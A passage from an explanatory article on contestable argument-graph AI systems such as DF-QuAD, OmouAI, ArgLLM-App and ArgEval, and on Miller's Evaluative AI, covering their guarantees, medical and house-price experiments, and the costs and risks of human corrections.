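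### What the rule guarantees

Freedman and colleagues proved two properties of DF-QuAD. Both depend on whether an argument is for or against the claim, which anyone can work out by counting the attacks on the path from the argument to the claim. The argument is for the claim if the number is even and against it if the number is odd. For example, the kidney test favours drug X because it attacks an argument against drug X, which makes two attacks.

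- **Changing a score:** raising the base score of an argument on the claim's side never lowers the claim's final strength, and raising the score of an argument on the other side never raises it.
- **Adding an argument:** a new argument on the claim's side never lowers the claim's final strength, and a new one on the other side never raises it.

Lowering a score or removing an argument has the reverse effect. So a doctor who adds a reason to prescribe the drug can't accidentally make the system less favourable to it, as could easily happen with a chatbot.

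But the claim's strength may not change at all. If the patient also had a certain and fatal allergy to drug X, an argument with a strength of 1, the attackers' combined strength would be 1 whatever happened to the kidney argument, so the new test would rightly make no difference. Quadratic energy satisfies stricter versions of the two properties, under which the claim's strength does change but may still not cross the threshold. *OmouAI* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) describes the properties as ensuring that a user's intervention always moves the verdict in the intended direction. This is a stronger guarantee than Freedman and colleagues proved for DF-QuAD, one of the rules OmouAI offers.

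The proof also applies only to graphs in which every argument has exactly one path to the claim, and it assumes that everything else stays the same. If a system had the language model rescore all the arguments after each correction, the verdict could move either way.

A person may not be able to get the result they want by changing only one part of the graph. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (2025) examines changes to the weights on the arrows, which set how much of each argument's strength reaches its target. It proves that a person can obtain a desired strength only if it lies within the range those weights allow. In the original drug X graph, with weights between 0 and 1, ignoring the trial gives the claim its lowest possible strength, 0.15, and ignoring the kidney disease gives it its highest, 0.80. A doctor who thinks 0.9 is right has to change a score or find another argument.

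Neither property depends on whether the challenger is right. In Freedman and colleagues' example, the model Mixtral gave an attacking argument a score of 0.9, and the system called a true claim false. A user noticed fallacious reasoning in the argument and lowered its score to 0.5, and the system then called the claim true. Lowering the score of a sound argument by the same amount would have changed the verdict just as easily. The example shows that the mechanism works, but the researchers already knew that the claim was true.

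### Tools for making corrections

ArgLLM-App, a web application by Dejl and colleagues, has a slider for each argument's score and buttons for adding supporters and attackers. Users can also type new information into a chat, and a language model decides which argument it supports or attacks. This is convenient, but a mistake by the model could reverse the effect of the correction. If it filed the kidney test as support for the kidney argument, DF-QuAD would correctly calculate a lower strength for the claim, when the doctor meant to raise it.

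OmouAI, a program for discussing public policy, guards against this. It proposes a link for each argument the user types, and the user confirms or redirects the link before the argument enters the graph. The user debates with simulated participants, such as people a policy would affect, experts who argue only from evidence, and a devil's advocate who only attacks. The program computes a verdict on the policy and on its effect on chosen goals, such as the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals.

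OmouAI scores a user's argument by how confident the user says they are, on a five-level scale. An overconfident user therefore has more influence than a careful one with the same evidence. This may be acceptable when someone is exploring a policy question alone, but a bank could not let loan applicants score their own arguments. It could let them add arguments for someone else to score. Users can also switch between weighing rules during the discussion, so someone who favours a conclusion can look for a rule that produces it.

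### Corrections that carry over to later patients

A correction in ArgLLM-App applies to only one graph. If the model makes the same mistake about the next patient, someone has to notice and correct it again. ArgEval, also by Dejl and colleagues, avoids this by reusing one general graph per treatment for all patients. A correction to that graph affects every later patient to whom the corrected argument applies. They call this global contestability.

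The researchers tested ArgEval on the brain tumour glioblastoma, using four clinical guidelines from European, American and British organisations. A language model found 179 treatments in the guidelines, and the researchers kept nine common ones, including surgery, two doses of radiotherapy and several drugs. In some variants, the model that wrote the arguments also received critical questions like Walton's, such as whether anything about the patient rules the treatment out.

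An oncologist chose four facts that affect treatment: the patient's age, everyday functioning, the tumour's location and a chemical marker in the tumour. The researchers added the patient's sex, which should make no difference. All combinations of the chosen values gave 360 patients, and a language model wrote a short description of each. The researchers then labelled every treatment for every patient as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended, using rules that the oncologist had reviewed. This gave 3,240 labels.

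The table shows how often each system's scores matched the labels, using two language models. Where the researchers tried four variants, it gives the lowest and highest results.

| System | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Language model scoring each treatment directly | 87.8% | 86.3% |
| 2024 system, adapted to several treatments | 84.3% to 86.8% | 82.2% to 86.2% |
| ArgEval, neutral start | 69.1% to 84.9% | 78.9% to 88.2% |
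| ArgEval, model sets the starting score | 44.3% to 69.2% | 62.8% to 76.9% |

The best of ArgEval's sixteen variants scored 88.2%, slightly better than either plain model. The worst scored only 44.3%, so a hospital could not assume its own version would do well. Dejl and colleagues suggest that the results vary so much because a flaw in a general graph affects every patient the graph applies to.

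Letting the model set the starting score made ArgEval worse in all eight comparisons, although it had made the 2024 system better at judging medical claims. The difference makes sense because ArgEval's model sets the score before it receives any information about the patient. A treatment that is usually good then starts with a high score even for a patient it would harm.

The measure of success is also lenient. A score between 0.5 and 1 matches "recommended", one between 0.25 and 0.75 matches "maybe recommended", and one between 0 and 0.5 matches "not recommended". Dejl and colleagues made the ranges overlap to reflect uncertainty in medicine, but 0.5 lies in all three, so a useless program that gave every treatment 0.5 would match every label. With a neutral start, ArgEval gives a treatment 0.5 when none of its arguments apply, which may account for some of the matches. A second measure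 compares a system's ranking of the treatments with the correct ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement. The best variant scored 0.977, and the plain models scored 0.958 and 0.953, so the variant's good result doesn't come only from the lenient ranges.

ArgEval also needs little computation, because the language model only has to extract the relevant facts for each patient. Even its most verbose variant generated less than half as much text as the less verbose plain model, and less than an eighth as much as the least verbose version of the 2024 system.

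To test global corrections, Dejl and colleagues took a variant with middling results and examined its mistakes on one patient. It had ranked the higher dose of radiotherapy and surgery, both unsuitable, above a suitable drug. They made two corrections:

- For the higher dose, four arguments that it suits patients who function well outweighed two arguments that a lower dose is usually better for elderly people. The researchers slightly lowered the scores of the four and raised those of the two, until the treatment's score fell just below 0.5.
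- For surgery, the graph already contained the right objections, but the model had not realised that they applied to a tumour in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. The researchers clarified the descriptions of two facts that the model had to extract.

These corrections raised the share of matched labels across all 360 patients from 80.1% to 87.8%, a net gain of about 250 labels. The ranking score rose from 0.965 to 0.978. The corrected variant did slightly better than every other system that used the same language model.

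This is a large gain from studying one patient, but the test made such a gain easier to achieve. The 360 patients are combinations of a few values, so a third of them have a tumour in the thalamus, and half are 75 or 85 years old. Real patients vary more, so fewer of them would be affected by the fault that a doctor had corrected. The researchers also had the correct labels. The two properties of DF-QuAD cover only the first correction, because the second changed an instruction to a language model, and nobody can guarantee how the model will respond.

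Before making a global correction, a person also has to decide whether the mistake is in the facts about the patient or in the general rule. In the drug X case, the kidney test is a fact about one patient, and the argument that damaged kidneys let the drug build up is still sound. If, instead of correcting the fact about this patient, the doctor lowered that argument's score from 0.7 to 0.07 in a graph the whole hospital shared, the system would recommend drug X to the next patient whose kidneys really were failing. ArgEval lets users correct a patient's extracted facts separately from the general graph.

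### Evidence without a recommendation

All these systems give a verdict or a score for each option and let people challenge it. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) argues that for many decisions the system shouldn't give a recommendation at all. Miller imagines two friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and why. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you suggest. Miller thinks most decision tools resemble Bluster, and proposes Evaluative AI, an approach that resembles Prudence.

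Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It highlights the three reasonably likely diagnoses out of seven possible ones, without showing which is most likely. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, sees that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support this diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can examine the other diagnoses in the same way before making a decision.

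The main argument for this design is that a recommendation makes people fixate on one option. Explaining the recommendation then gives them reasons for that option and against the others, but doesn't help them with an alternative they may prefer. Miller also cites a 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists by Rudolph. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The best performers settled on an idea early and then looked for evidence against it.

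Miller recommends the approach for medium- or high-stakes decisions that people make infrequently and are accountable for. Miller acknowledges that people who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence too. The approach will probably also take more mental effort.

In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on 302 people, who judged whether each of twelve houses had a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw facts about the house, such as its age. The researchers used Good's weight of evidence to show how strongly each fact favoured a price. The model's prediction was wrong for six of the houses.

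| What people saw | Chose the model's answer when it was wrong | Chose a different answer when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and the evidence on it | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| Same evidence, recommendation hidden | 54.2% | 41.3% |
| Evidence on all three prices, no recommendation | 53.3% | 24.4% |

People given evidence on all three prices agreed with right predictions 22 points more often than with wrong ones, versus 8 points among people who saw a recommendation. They took no longer, and their judgements were more accurate on a measure that also accounts for confidence. Simply hiding the recommendation worked much less well, because people couldn't tell which price the evidence referred to.

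The advantage depends on how often the model is wrong, which was half the time here. If it had been right about 90% of the houses and people had behaved in the same way, those who saw a recommendation would have chosen the wrong price at most 26% of the time, compared with at least 27% for those who didn't. Bad evidence can also mislead people who see no recommendation. For one expensive house, the evidence favoured a medium price, and all the participants chose that price.

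In a later experiment, Benk and Miller (2026, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*) had 290 people judge whether a theme was present in a set of sixteen words, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, and those who only saw a recommendation took 28.9, but their accuracy did not differ significantly.

The recommendations did change the kind of mistakes people made. People who saw a recommendation needed less evidence before they said a theme was present, while people whose AI gave no recommendation kept roughly the same standard as people with no AI. Knowing more about the subject did not prevent this. Benk and Miller call it a hidden bias and warn that it could lead to more false accusations in a police investigation. But people without AI were very reluctant to say a theme was present, so lowering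 the standard somewhat was not necessarily harmful.

### Turning Evaluative AI into an argument graph

*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes using argument graphs to organise the evidence. In its three-layer example, symptoms such as a cough or a high fever support or attack diagnoses such as viral pneumonia, and the diagnoses support or attack treatments. A diagnosis is thus both a conclusion from the symptoms and a reason for or against a treatment. The weight-of-evidence method in the house-price experiment could not represent this dual role. When every argument starts with a strength of 0.5, a method related to DF-QuAD gives antiviral drugs and antibiotics a strength of 0.40 each, and a drug that opens the airways 0.31.

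The proposal sets out seven principles for ranking the options. Four are formal requirements that several existing weighing rules meet. For example, new evidence for an option should never lower its rank, and two options with the same evidence should rank equally. The other three are that people should be able to understand the ranking, that they should be able to contest it, and that a small change in the evidence should not cause a large change in the order. Yin and colleagues don't know whether existing rules meet this last requirement. The drug X graph suggests it may be hard to meet, since a doubt with a score of 0.15 reversed the verdict.

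The result may no longer count as Evaluative AI. A doctor who sees one treatment at the top of a list may well treat it as a recommendation, even though Yin and colleagues say that the ranking is not a final decision. Miller warned in 2023 that showing each option's probability might make people fixate on the most likely one. A system could reduce this risk by showing the arguments first and the ranking only on request. The proposal includes no experiment with users, so nobody knows yet how they would respond.

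### What corrections cost

Checking a graph takes time. ArgLLM-App limits graphs to two layers to avoid overloading users, but each argument can have up to four supporters and four attackers, so a full graph has 8 arguments in the first layer and 64 in the second. A user who spent 20 seconds on each would need 24 minutes. Vasileiou and colleagues list among the field's open questions whether inspecting and correcting arguments takes longer than working alone, and how easily people can find the mistakes. A program could point users to the arguments that affect the verdict most, but this would not reveal an important argument that is missing from the graph.

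People also reverse correct decisions. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of AI advice, separates corrective overrides, where a person rejects wrong advice, from detrimental overrides, where the person rejects right advice. Suppose a system is right about 85 of 100 patients. If doctors correct 9 of its 15 mistakes but also reverse 9 of its 85 right verdicts, the final decisions are still right for 85 patients. At this accuracy, doctors who correct 60% of the mistakes improve the results only if they reverse fewer than about 11% of the right verdicts.

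No guarantee about the weighing rule protects against a mistaken correction, because the rule applies it just as it would a good one. If the correction is global, the mistake also affects later patients. Yin and colleagues add that users may supply misleading evidence, by accident or on purpose. They suggest limiting who can contribute and giving more weight to trusted contributors. A hospital could also rerun past cases with each proposed correction and have a second doctor review every verdict that changes.

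Finally, correcting the graph does not change the language model. The corrected trace accurately explains the new verdict, because the rule computed that verdict from the doctor's argument. But if the doctor gives the model the original case again, the model may write the same kidney argument with the same score. ArgEval keeps a correction in its general graph until someone rebuilds the graph from the guidelines. In a system like Qlt-Arg, where a language model makes the final decision, even the current verdict may not reflect the correction.

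Changing the model itself requires more training. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* describes one method. A second model rewrites only the part of a reasoning trace that contains the mistake, and the first model trains on that short passage. A hospital could try something similar with its doctors' corrections, but the effects would be harder to predict than those of editing a graph. Changing one score in a graph affects only the results that depend on it, while training on one correction adjusts weights that the model also uses for other patients.
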